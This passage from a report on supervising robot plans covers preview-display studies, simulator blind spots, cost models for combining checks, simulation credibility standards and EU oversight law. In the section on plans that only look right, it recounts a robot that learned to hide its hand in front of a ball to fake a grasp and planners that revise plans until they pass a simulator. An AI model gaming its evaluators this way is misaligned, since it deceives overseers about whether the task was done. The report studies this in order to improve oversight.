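| | Watching the real arm | Preview on a monitor | Preview in a headset |
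|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per motion | Not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 3.38 | 5.28 |

The sensitivity score guards against the problem with the PerceptTwin plans. It is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who answers "collision" more often raises both rates, so suspicion alone earns no credit. By this measure, people with the headset were much better at telling safe motions from unsafe ones.

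Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with the headset than with the monitor, which the paper reports as a 15% increase. The headset also saved 7.4 seconds per motion, or 38%. An earlier version of the study, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), gives the time saving as 62% from the same averages, apparently by dividing the 7.4 seconds by the shorter time instead of the longer one.

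Most supervisors have only a monitor, so the monitor result matters more to them. The preview on the monitor was not significantly better than simply watching the arm with a stop button. Participants complained that moving the viewpoint with a mouse was awkward and confusing. The scan may also have made the preview less useful. It came from a single sensor near the robot, and the blocks hid one another from any one position, so parts of some blocks were probably missing from the picture. People with the headset could walk around the real blocks, so much of its advantage may have come from a better view of the obstacles rather than of the motion.

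Practice may also have helped. Everyone watched the real arm first, then saw the same 14 motions in both previews. The researchers alternated the order of the monitor and the headset, so practice can't easily explain the difference between those two, but it could have improved the results for both relative to watching the real arm.

Even with the headset, people were wrong about a quarter of the time. If they missed collisions and rejected sound plans at the same rate, and 50 of 1,000 plans would cause a collision, they would catch 38 of the 50 but reject 228 of the 950 sound plans. With the monitor, they would catch 33 and reject 323. The researchers told people to be quick as well as accurate and did not penalise mistakes, so a careful supervisor might do better.

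A later study, *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), had a similar result. People assembled an object alongside a robot that followed a script. They collided with the robot less often in the condition where they were more aware of it, apparently the one with the headset, but the time they took hardly changed. The preview helped people keep out of the robot's way, which is useful but mostly involves predicting the robot's actions.

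### More previews without more success

Schroder and colleagues' study of the tabletop interface SHRIMP can't compare having a simulation with having none, because all three versions of the interface included one.

Running a simulation more often doesn't guarantee a better result. In one study, people ran the simulation 7.6 times on average when they could see and edit the full plan, compared with 4.3 times when they could only read the main steps. They also revised their plans more often and reported a heavier workload, but how much of the task they completed did not differ significantly between the two versions. Perhaps they used the extra runs to check small edits, or the ten-minute limit cancelled out any benefit.

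Operators who use previews tend to value them. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) credits a preview of the next motions at the DARPA Robotics Challenge with making the operators more confident and the team more reliable. This judgement comes from practice, and greater confidence is a benefit only if the predictions also improve. Teams that simulated their moves at the challenge were more successful, which also suggests that previews help, but those teams may simply have been better prepared.

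### A dry shelf on the screen

Suppose a supervisor worries that the jug will spill, then watches a simulation that leaves out the water and shows the jug arriving on a dry shelf. The simulated shelf would be dry whether or not the real jug would spill, so it isn't evidence that the water will stay in the jug. This is easy to forget because the video seems to show the whole event, not just the parts someone chose to model.

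SHRIMP has a physics engine, so its users can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin falls in or out. But its simulated robot differs from the real one. The simulated fingers use direct control of torque, or turning force. The real grippers don't support this, so the system approximates it. The researchers also chose by hand where the robot should grasp each object so that it would grip reliably during the study. A supervisor who relied on the simulated grip with an unfamiliar jug would not have a hand-chosen grasp to make it reliable.

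A simulation can improve some predictions and worsen others. In an invented example, a supervisor reviews 50 bad plans, of which 30 include an impossible step and 20 would spill water. Without a simulation, the supervisor catches 60% of each kind, or 18 impossible steps and 12 spills. With a simulation that leaves out the water, the supervisor catches 27 impossible steps but only 2 spills, because the video looks safe. The total falls from 30 to 29, although a study that tested only impossible steps would show a large improvement. Nobody seems to have measured the real trade-off.

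The two main experiments could not have measured overtrust, because their displays were never wrong in a way that mattered. In the PerceptTwin study, the correct answers seem to have come from the same rules as the error messages. In the study by Rosen and colleagues, the virtual arms showed recorded motions of the real one. To measure overtrust, researchers would have to include plans that succeed in simulation but fail on the robot, then count how many more of those plans people approve after seeing the video.

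Learned world models, whose videos often show a success where the real robot fails, would be good material for such a test.

### Do realistic pictures make it worse?

PerceptTwin finds object shapes in two ways, and they differ in how easily a supervisor can notice the simulation's errors. The library method sometimes made obvious substitutions, such as a pickup truck for a van. A supervisor who sees the wrong vehicle knows the simulation is only a rough likeness. The generated models look much more like the real objects, but the generator has to make up any side the cameras didn't see. A convincing handle on the hidden side of a jug may be the wrong size, and even a good likeness doesn't show how heavy or slippery the jug is.

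A realistic simulation can also lead supervisors to reject a sound plan. PerceptTwin shows objects moving but records other changes only as text. After the robot slices an onion, the simulated onion still looks whole, so someone who relied on the picture would think the slicing had failed.

Realistic pictures may persuade people more than they should, but these studies don't test this. PerceptTwin's user study used only the generated models. A fair test would show people the same simulated motion with crude and with realistic objects, and check whether the realistic objects made them more confident without making them more accurate.

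There is some evidence that people can't easily tell how much a display is helping them. In the arm study, participants using the monitor felt slightly less able to predict collisions than when they watched the real arm, yet they got slightly more answers right. Neither difference was significant. With the headset, both their ratings and accuracy rose. All 32 participants enjoyed the headset most, though the researchers acknowledge that its novelty may be part of the reason.

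### Plans that only look right

The best-known example of a robot that only looked successful comes from a simulation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and asked which was better. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robots learned to score well with that program. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera. People saw only the camera's view, so they couldn't tell that it wasn't holding the ball. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

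The robot learned to deceive people without being programmed to, because its training rewarded whatever people approved, and placing a hand in front of a ball is easier than grasping it.

The same thing can happen without any training, if a system keeps revising a plan until it looks right. Suppose that of 100 first drafts, 60 are sound, 30 have a fault that shows in the simulation, and 10 have a fault that doesn't. If the planner replaces every draft that visibly fails until it gets one that passes, the failure rate falls from 40% to 10/70, or about 14%. But every remaining fault is one the simulation doesn't show, so a supervisor who watches the same simulation will catch none of them.

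The planners that revised their plans with PerceptTwin's feedback fit this description. Their plans improved greatly by the simulator's standards, and any faults left in the approved plans were ones neither the simulator nor the judge had detected. A supervisor reviewing such a plan should look for problems that the simulation doesn't cover.

A planner can also exploit errors in the numbers. Take the tray that stops dead against the lip of the shelf, with 20 cm free in front of the jug. Suppose the planner looks for the fastest speed at which the simulated jug stays on the tray. With a friction coefficient of *μ*, that speed is

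*v* = √(2*μg* × 0.20 m)

For a friction coefficient of 0.3, this gives a speed of about 1.08 m/s, and the video shows the jug stopping right at the edge. If the true coefficient is even slightly lower, the real jug slides over the edge. This happens about half the time when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A planner that chose its speed for other reasons would seldom choose one so exactly at the limit.

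There seems to be little later evidence of supervisors approving a real robot's plans that had come to look right in this way. Newer systems are still rewarded for looking right, though. For example, Tu and colleagues rewarded their world model for videos that looked physically plausible, which could also make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

### Better displays

The evidence most directly supports error messages, because the clearest gain in the PerceptTwin study came in cases where they could appear. A message should name the step that failed and the reason, such as "cannot open the fridge while holding the mug". Error messages work only for faults that someone has written a rule for.

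Drawing the planned motion over the real scene also has experimental support. The supervisor sees every real object, whether or not the robot's map contains it, which removes one source of omissions. But the virtual arm has to be in the right place, and Rosen and colleagues noticed that it drifted by several centimetres over long use, enough to make a collision look like a near miss. They showed the motion as a still trail of arms because people in early tests had to watch an animation several times. A trail is good for finding collisions but does not show speed, so it would be a poor way to judge whether water will spill.

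The supervisor should be able to choose the viewpoint, to prevent plans that only look right. Someone looking from the side would have seen the gap that the simulated hand hid. A supervisor could also ask for a check that doesn't depend on pictures, such as lifting the object slightly to see whether it comes up with the hand.

Showing several runs would address uncertainty about friction or grip. In the earlier example, the jug went over the edge in 18% of runs, so a supervisor who watches ten runs with different friction coefficients has an 86% chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of seeing it fall at least once.

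Showing only the worst run would alarm supervisors more than it would inform them. Even a plan that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, so many good plans would come with a video of a failure. The display should also show how often that result occurred, for instance "worst of 100 runs; the jug fell in 18". The worst run shows the supervisor what to watch for, and the count shows how likely it is. This seems sensible, but this report has no experiment testing whether it helps supervisors make better decisions.

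Planners can also use pessimistic runs. Requiring the jug to stay on the tray even with a coefficient of 0.2, two standard deviations below the best estimate, lowers the speed limit from 1.08 to about 0.89 m/s. This cuts the chance that the real jug comes off the tray from about half to about 2%, provided that the spread of coefficients is right.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* suggests using colour to show whether a planned motion is feasible. This could save the supervisor time, but a supervisor who sees a green arm carrying a full jug might think the water won't spill, when the program has checked only the robot's joints. A label such as "no collisions found; liquids not simulated" would be harder to misread, though less elegant.

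Supervisors should see the results of real attempts alongside the simulated ones. The instructions for Sheidlower and colleagues' study give the example of a robot that estimates it will pour corn into a pan successfully 8 times out of 10, but has poured milk successfully only 3 times out of 5. The estimated success rate was the only information in that study that made people's predictions more accurate. A simulator could come with a similar record, such as "predicted success for 20 similar plans; 14 worked". Someone would first have to run those 20 plans on the real robot, including some that the supervisor would have been tempted to reject.

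## When should simulation count for more than human judgement?

When a simulator and a supervisor disagree about whether a plan is safe, a workable rule is to use the check, or combination of checks, expected to do the least harm by passing bad plans and rejecting sound ones. Knowing which of the two is better at physics isn't enough to decide, because both can make either error, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

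### What each check costs

For *N* plans, the expected cost is:

expected cost = *N* × [*b* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *b*) × *u* × *F*]

As before, *b* is the base rate, *m* the rate of misses among bad plans and *u* the rate of false alarms among sound ones. *M* is the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm.

In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 plans would fail. Approving a plan that fails does 100 units of harm, such as minutes lost, and rejecting a sound plan does 1. The supervisor catches 80% of the bad plans and rejects 10% of the sound ones. The simulator models only 70% of the failures, perhaps collisions but not spills. It catches 95% of the failures it models and none of the others, and it rejects 2% of the sound plans. The supervisor's errors are independent of the simulator's.

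| Who can reject a plan | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| The supervisor | 10 | 95 | 1,095 |
| The simulator | 16.75 | 19 | 1,694 |
| Only both together | 23.4 | 1.9 | 2,342 |
| Either one | 3.35 | 112.1 | 447 |

The simulator raises a fifth as many false alarms as the supervisor, but it does worse on its own because it misses all 15 failures it doesn't model. It would have to model about 83% of failures to match the supervisor.

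The best arrangement is to let either the simulator or the supervisor reject a plan. Requiring both to object is worse than using either alone. An employer could do this by accident if supervisors look only at the plans the simulator has flagged and can dismiss its warnings.

### When a second check is worth adding

A second check that can also reject plans pays for itself when:

extra bad plans caught × *M* > extra sound plans rejected × *F*

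Adding the simulator to the supervisor catches 6.65 more bad plans and rejects 17.1 more sound ones, so it is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the supervisor to the simulator catches 13.4 more bad plans but rejects 93.1 more sound ones, so it is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about seven times as bad.

If the simulator modelled every kind of failure, the supervisor would catch only two more bad plans and would still add 93.1 false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 47 times as bad as a false alarm to justify keeping the supervisor. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the simulator alone makes errors equivalent to 44 false alarms, and the simulator and supervisor together make errors equivalent to 117.

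The simulator should decide alone only when it covers nearly every way the plan could fail and a miss does fairly little harm. If only one of these conditions holds, combining the simulator with the supervisor's vote still gives a lower total loss. The totals are 146 against 187 with the original, incomplete simulator and a loss of 10 per miss, and 162 against 269 with a complete simulator and a loss of 100 per miss. A robot that sorts empty plastic boxes might meet both conditions, but one that carries boiling soup would not.

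Existing tools are less accurate than this hypothetical simulator. Kambara and Sugiura's program predicts success from a picture and a path. If it kept its published error rates and its errors were independent of the supervisor's, adding it would be worthwhile once a miss was about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. For the repaired world model by Xu and colleagues, which rejected 38% of sound plans, the threshold is about 47 times.

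### When the two disagree

The same example gives a rule for single plans. If a plan has a probability *p* of failing, rejecting it is cheaper when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

That threshold is about 1% when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 9% when it is 10 times as bad. The table shows how likely a plan is to fail after each pair of verdicts.

| Simulator | Supervisor | Number of plans | Share that would fail |
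|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Approves | 841 | 0.4% |
| Passes | Rejects | 107 | 13% |
| Rejects | Approves | 24 | 28% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 29 | 93% |

When the simulator passes a plan and the supervisor objects, the supervisor is wrong about seven times out of eight. The objection should still stop the plan, because a 13% chance of failure is above both thresholds. With a simulator that models everything, the chance falls to about 2%, and the plan should go ahead despite the objection if missing a failure is only 10 times as bad as stopping a sound plan.

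A warning from the simulator alone is more than twice as likely to be right as an objection from the supervisor alone. The supervisor should therefore dismiss such a warning only for a specific reason, such as the simulator showing a box that someone has since moved.

### Shared blind spots and lazy checking

The combined cost of 447 depends on the supervisor catching 80% of the failures that the simulator doesn't model. A supervisor who catches 80% overall could do much worse on those. If they catch 33 of the 35 modelled failures but only 7 of the 15 unmodelled ones, the cost rises to about 922. If they instead catch 25 of the modelled failures and all 15 unmodelled ones, it falls to about 162.

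All three supervisors catch 40 of the 50 bad plans, so a test of overall accuracy would not distinguish them. An employer who already has a good simulator should choose and train supervisors to catch the problems the simulator leaves out.

The supervisor may also check less carefully because the simulator is there. If their catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, the combined cost rises to about 950, which removes most of the benefit. If it drops below about 41%, the employer would have done better not to buy the simulator. These figures assume that the supervisor still rejects 10% of sound plans. A less careful supervisor would probably reject fewer, but that saves little at these prices.

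In practice, nobody knows these rates exactly. The example is most useful for showing which unknown matters most. Here, the share of failures the simulator leaves out matters far more than its accuracy on the rest.

### Who should check what on the tray

The strengths and weaknesses described so far suggest how to divide the work on the tray plan, but no experiment has tested this division.

| Question | Best check | Reason |
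|---|---|---|
| Does the jug's handle clear the side of the shelf? | Simulator | It can measure gaps of a few millimetres, if the map and object shapes are accurate |
| Can the arm reach the back of the shelf without twisting the tray? | Simulator | The supervisor can't see the limits of the arm's joints |
| Will the shelf bear the load? | Simulator, or a simple sum | The answer depends on numbers, not on appearance |
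| Does the gripper let go only after the tray is fully on the shelf? | Simulator | People often get the order of events wrong |
| Is there a glass on the shelf that the robot hasn't noticed? | Supervisor | The simulator contains only what is on the map |
| Is the jug full, and is the tray wet? | Supervisor | The simulator uses whatever values someone gave it |
| Could a child pull the jug down afterwards? | Supervisor | This is a judgement about what is acceptable |
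| Will the jug slide or the water spill at this speed? | Physical trial | Small errors in friction or water level can change the answer |

The supervisor's rows are about whether the simulator has the right scene and whether anybody wants the result, and they require little prediction of motion. People are fairly well suited to these judgements, although they also leave things out of their mental pictures. A supervisor could reduce the risk of missing something by comparing the simulated shelf with the real one, object by object, before watching anything move.

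Simulation should count for more than human judgement when a plan has many steps, because people find it hard to sense how small risks add up. If each of 20 steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works only 82% of the time. A supervisor who judges each step safe may approve a plan that fails almost one time in five. A simulator that varies the starting conditions can carry a small error, such as a cup placed 5 mm too far left, into every later step. It loses this advantage when the plan includes several collisions between loose objects, because its own errors then grow too fast.

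### A slow or partial trial

When neither the supervisor nor the simulator is reliable, the robot can try part of the plan under safer conditions. In the invented example, the two disagree about 130 plans, of which 110 are sound, so rejecting them all would produce 110 false alarms. If trials did no damage and always showed whether a plan was sound, testing all 130 would be better than rejecting them as long as each trial was less than about 85% as burdensome as a false alarm.

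A slow trial can miss a spill that would happen at full speed, because halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter. The 60 cm slide needs 2.4 m/s² if the arm completes it in one second, but only 0.6 m/s² over two seconds. In a jug 10 cm across, the water would rise about 3 mm at the back wall at the lower speed, instead of 12 mm. A jug filled to 5 mm below the rim would therefore spill at full speed but not in the trial. The supervisor can correct for this by raising the speed in stages, or by having the robot carry the jug at full speed over a sink.

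A trial can also provide a value that the simulator lacks, such as the friction coefficient. If the arm moves the tray at 0.5 m/s against a fixed stop, the jug slides 4.3 cm with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and 5.1 cm with a coefficient of 0.25. Both distances are well within the 20 cm of free space, but at 1 m/s the jug would stay on the tray only with the higher coefficient. Measuring the slide with a ruler in the harmless slower trial can therefore show whether the jug would stay on at 1 m/s, which the supervisor could not judge by eye and the simulator could not predict reliably from its default friction setting.

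### How a simulator earns trust

Engineers in other fields have written guidance on when to rely on a simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) goes back to the reviews that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. It has 43 requirements, and how strictly a project should follow them depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision relies on the simulation.

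NASA combines these in a grid with five levels of each. The table below shows part of it, with household examples added.

| Evidence for the decision | Minor harm (spilled water) | Severe injury (a bad scald) | Death or permanent disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Managers decide | Follow the standard fully | Follow the standard fully |
| Simulation balanced by some real observations | Managers decide | Managers decide | Follow the standard fully |
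| Mostly real observations | No strong need | Managers decide | Managers decide |

The grid is guidance, and projects may adjust it. Under it, a robotics team that can't show that its simulator is accurate can run more real trials and rely on the simulator less.

The standard grades several aspects of a simulation from 0 to 4. Validation, the comparison with reality, is the most relevant to a supervisor:

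- **Level 0:** there isn't enough evidence.
- **Level 1:** the underlying model makes sense for the problem.
- **Level 2:** at least some important results match measurements from a similar system.
- **Level 3:** all important results match measurements from the real system in a representative environment, over much of the range in which it will work.
- **Level 4:** all results match measurements from the real system in its actual environment, over the whole range.

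Results from a more detailed simulation can stand in for measurements, provided that simulation has itself reached the level in question.

Each of a simulator's outputs can match reality under a different range of conditions. A kitchen simulator might therefore be at level 3 for where a dry jug comes to rest and level 0 for spilled water. The many checks on Perseverance's digital twin wouldn't by themselves justify a high level.

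A match between simulation and measurements can also be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. At a minimum, the standard requires their uncertainty ranges to overlap. A prediction that a jug will slide "between 0 and 40 cm" overlaps almost any result, so projects also have to define in advance what counts as a good match.

The advice on reporting is to record what nobody has validated and to pass on dissenting opinions about whether the results are credible. This would help supervisors directly. For example, a supervisor who reads "simulation passed; one engineer doubts the friction value" would know to check the friction value.

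ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies similar reasoning to medical devices. An engineer first states the question the model should help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The risk of relying on the model depends on how much it influences the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence. This makes it hard to call a simulator "validated" without saying for what use. A simulator that is good enough for choosing between two grippers may not be good enough for approving a plan that involves a jug of boiling soup.

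The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers use virtual tests as part of their evidence if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose. Robot makers could use the same structure, but a kitchen robot's simulator has to predict what happens when objects touch, while a car's mostly has to test whether the car avoids them.

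A supervisor may not have time to read five or more separate grades. The SmartSE project group's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, proposes a "credibility level" as a qualitative link between simulation engineers and decision-makers. However, NASA warns against combining its grades, since excellent record-keeping can't make up for failing to model water.

These methods are less settled for learned world models, which have no friction coefficient that anyone can inspect. NASA (2025) added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard.

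### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator that is always too optimistic can still be useful if someone measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some cases both in simulation and on the real robot. Their estimate of the robot's average score is:

corrected average = average simulated score over all cases + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired cases

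Suppose a simulator predicts success in 78% of all cases. In 60 paired cases, it predicts 48 successes (80%), but the real robot succeeds 39 times (65%). Subtracting this 15-point difference from 78% gives a corrected success rate of 63%.

The researchers tested the method on a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm scored 0 if it never grasped the object, 1 if it completed the task, and something in between for partial success. One test measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The simulator replaced over a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed for this precision.

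A second test used π0, a general-purpose robot policy, after extra training on seven objects. Across four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulator apparently distinguished the hardest position from the easier ones, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easier ones. Supervisors may face the same problem with plans that have already passed several checks, because those plans no longer differ in obvious ways.

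Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both kinds of score are equally spread out and there are many simulated runs, the correlation between them must exceed 0.5. If a simulator doesn't meet this condition, running it more won't help.

The guarantee also requires all the cases to come from the same range of situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. They took the extra simulated objects from a separate library and removed those unlike the real ones. A team would lose the guarantee more completely if it measured the bias on ordinary plans and then let a planner revise its plans until they passed the simulator.

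Correcting a simulator's average error doesn't correct its prediction for any one plan. Paired trials, which run the same plan in simulation and on the real robot, can show how often the simulator misses failures, but only if enough of the plans fail. If 5% of plans fail, 60 trials would contain about three failures. Even if the simulator predicted all three, the share of failures it predicts in the long run could be as low as about 37%. To measure that share, a team has to run many plans that it expects to fail, preferably with unbreakable objects such as plastic jugs.

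### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

People don't always use a good simulator well. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and to choose between relying on their own judgement and an algorithm's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

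By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some participants in a simulated flight task had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

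The flight task is the closest of these studies to supervising a robot, because its participants had to notice what an automatic check had missed. None of the studies involved a simulation of a robot's plan. A simulated video of a jug arriving safely may persuade people more than a warning light does, since it looks like the event itself. But a supervisor standing beside the robot can see the real jug, while people forecasting students' results have no comparable direct view. The studies make it plausible that supervisors would trust a simulation too much or too little, but they can't show how common either error would be.

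In the invented example, a supervisor who ignores the simulator completely brings the cost back to 1,095. One who approves whatever passes in simulation and rejects whatever fails raises it to 1,694, which is the worse mistake. If the simulator left out fewer failures, ignoring it would be worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

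This doesn't contradict the example, in which the combination easily does best. In the example, each check can stop a plan and neither can cancel the other's objection. In many experiments on AI advice, a person sees the advice and then gives a single final answer, so they can abandon a correct judgement of their own. An employer could keep the checks separate by having supervisors record their own verdict, with a reason, before they see the simulator's. This would take a little time and leave a record of which verdict was right. The simulation couldn't help supervisors notice faults before they gave their verdict, so a second look afterwards makes sense, as long as they can then add objections but not withdraw them without a trial.

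### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the article as saying that they should also understand what the system can and can't do.

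Article 14 sets no minimum for how many bad plans a supervisor has to catch. It contains a warning about relying too much on a system, but none about ignoring a good one. If the AI system is itself a safety check and a supervisor can dismiss every warning alone, a plan is stopped only when the supervisor and the system both reject it. In the example, this was the most expensive arrangement apart from having no check. An employer could keep the power to override but require a trial or a second opinion before anyone overrides a warning.

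These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed how they apply to robots.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 14, start for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment |
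| 2 August 2028 | The same duties start for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery are due to apply |

Most robots count as machinery, so Article 14 won't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what that legislation contains. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own safety rules apply. IBF Solutions reports that an official correction moved the Regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. Some older guides give the earlier date.

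The new law also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI used only for convenience or better performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition might therefore exclude a program that chooses the fastest route for the tray but could cover a world model meant to stop dangerous plans. Whether the rules for high-risk AI apply also depends on whether the product needs an outside safety assessment.

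The Machinery Regulation gives the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine a formal role. According to a white paper by HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, the supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely. The machine's control system must also be able to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor has ordered the action. This division is sensible because it doesn't depend on the supervisor foreseeing every danger from a screen.

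The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. They cover industrial robots and the workplaces that use them, but not household robots. The standard still offers a precedent for slow trials, since it limits a robot's speed to 250 mm per second in the manual mode that people use to set it up at close range. If the tray hit the shelf's lip at that speed, the jug would slide only about 1 cm.

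Humanoids don't fit easily into the existing rules. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. According to Mint, an ISO panel is studying what can happen when a humanoid loses its balance and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

The stop button shows why a separate standard makes sense. An arm bolted to a table usually stops when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot can fall on the person next to it, and some now weigh nearly 90 kg. According to Mint, the founder of Neura Robotics says the company's 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. The software that froze WPI-CMU's robot while keeping its balance control running addressed the same problem. Without such a safeguard, a supervisor who wants to stop a walking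 robot has to predict in a fraction of a second where it will land.
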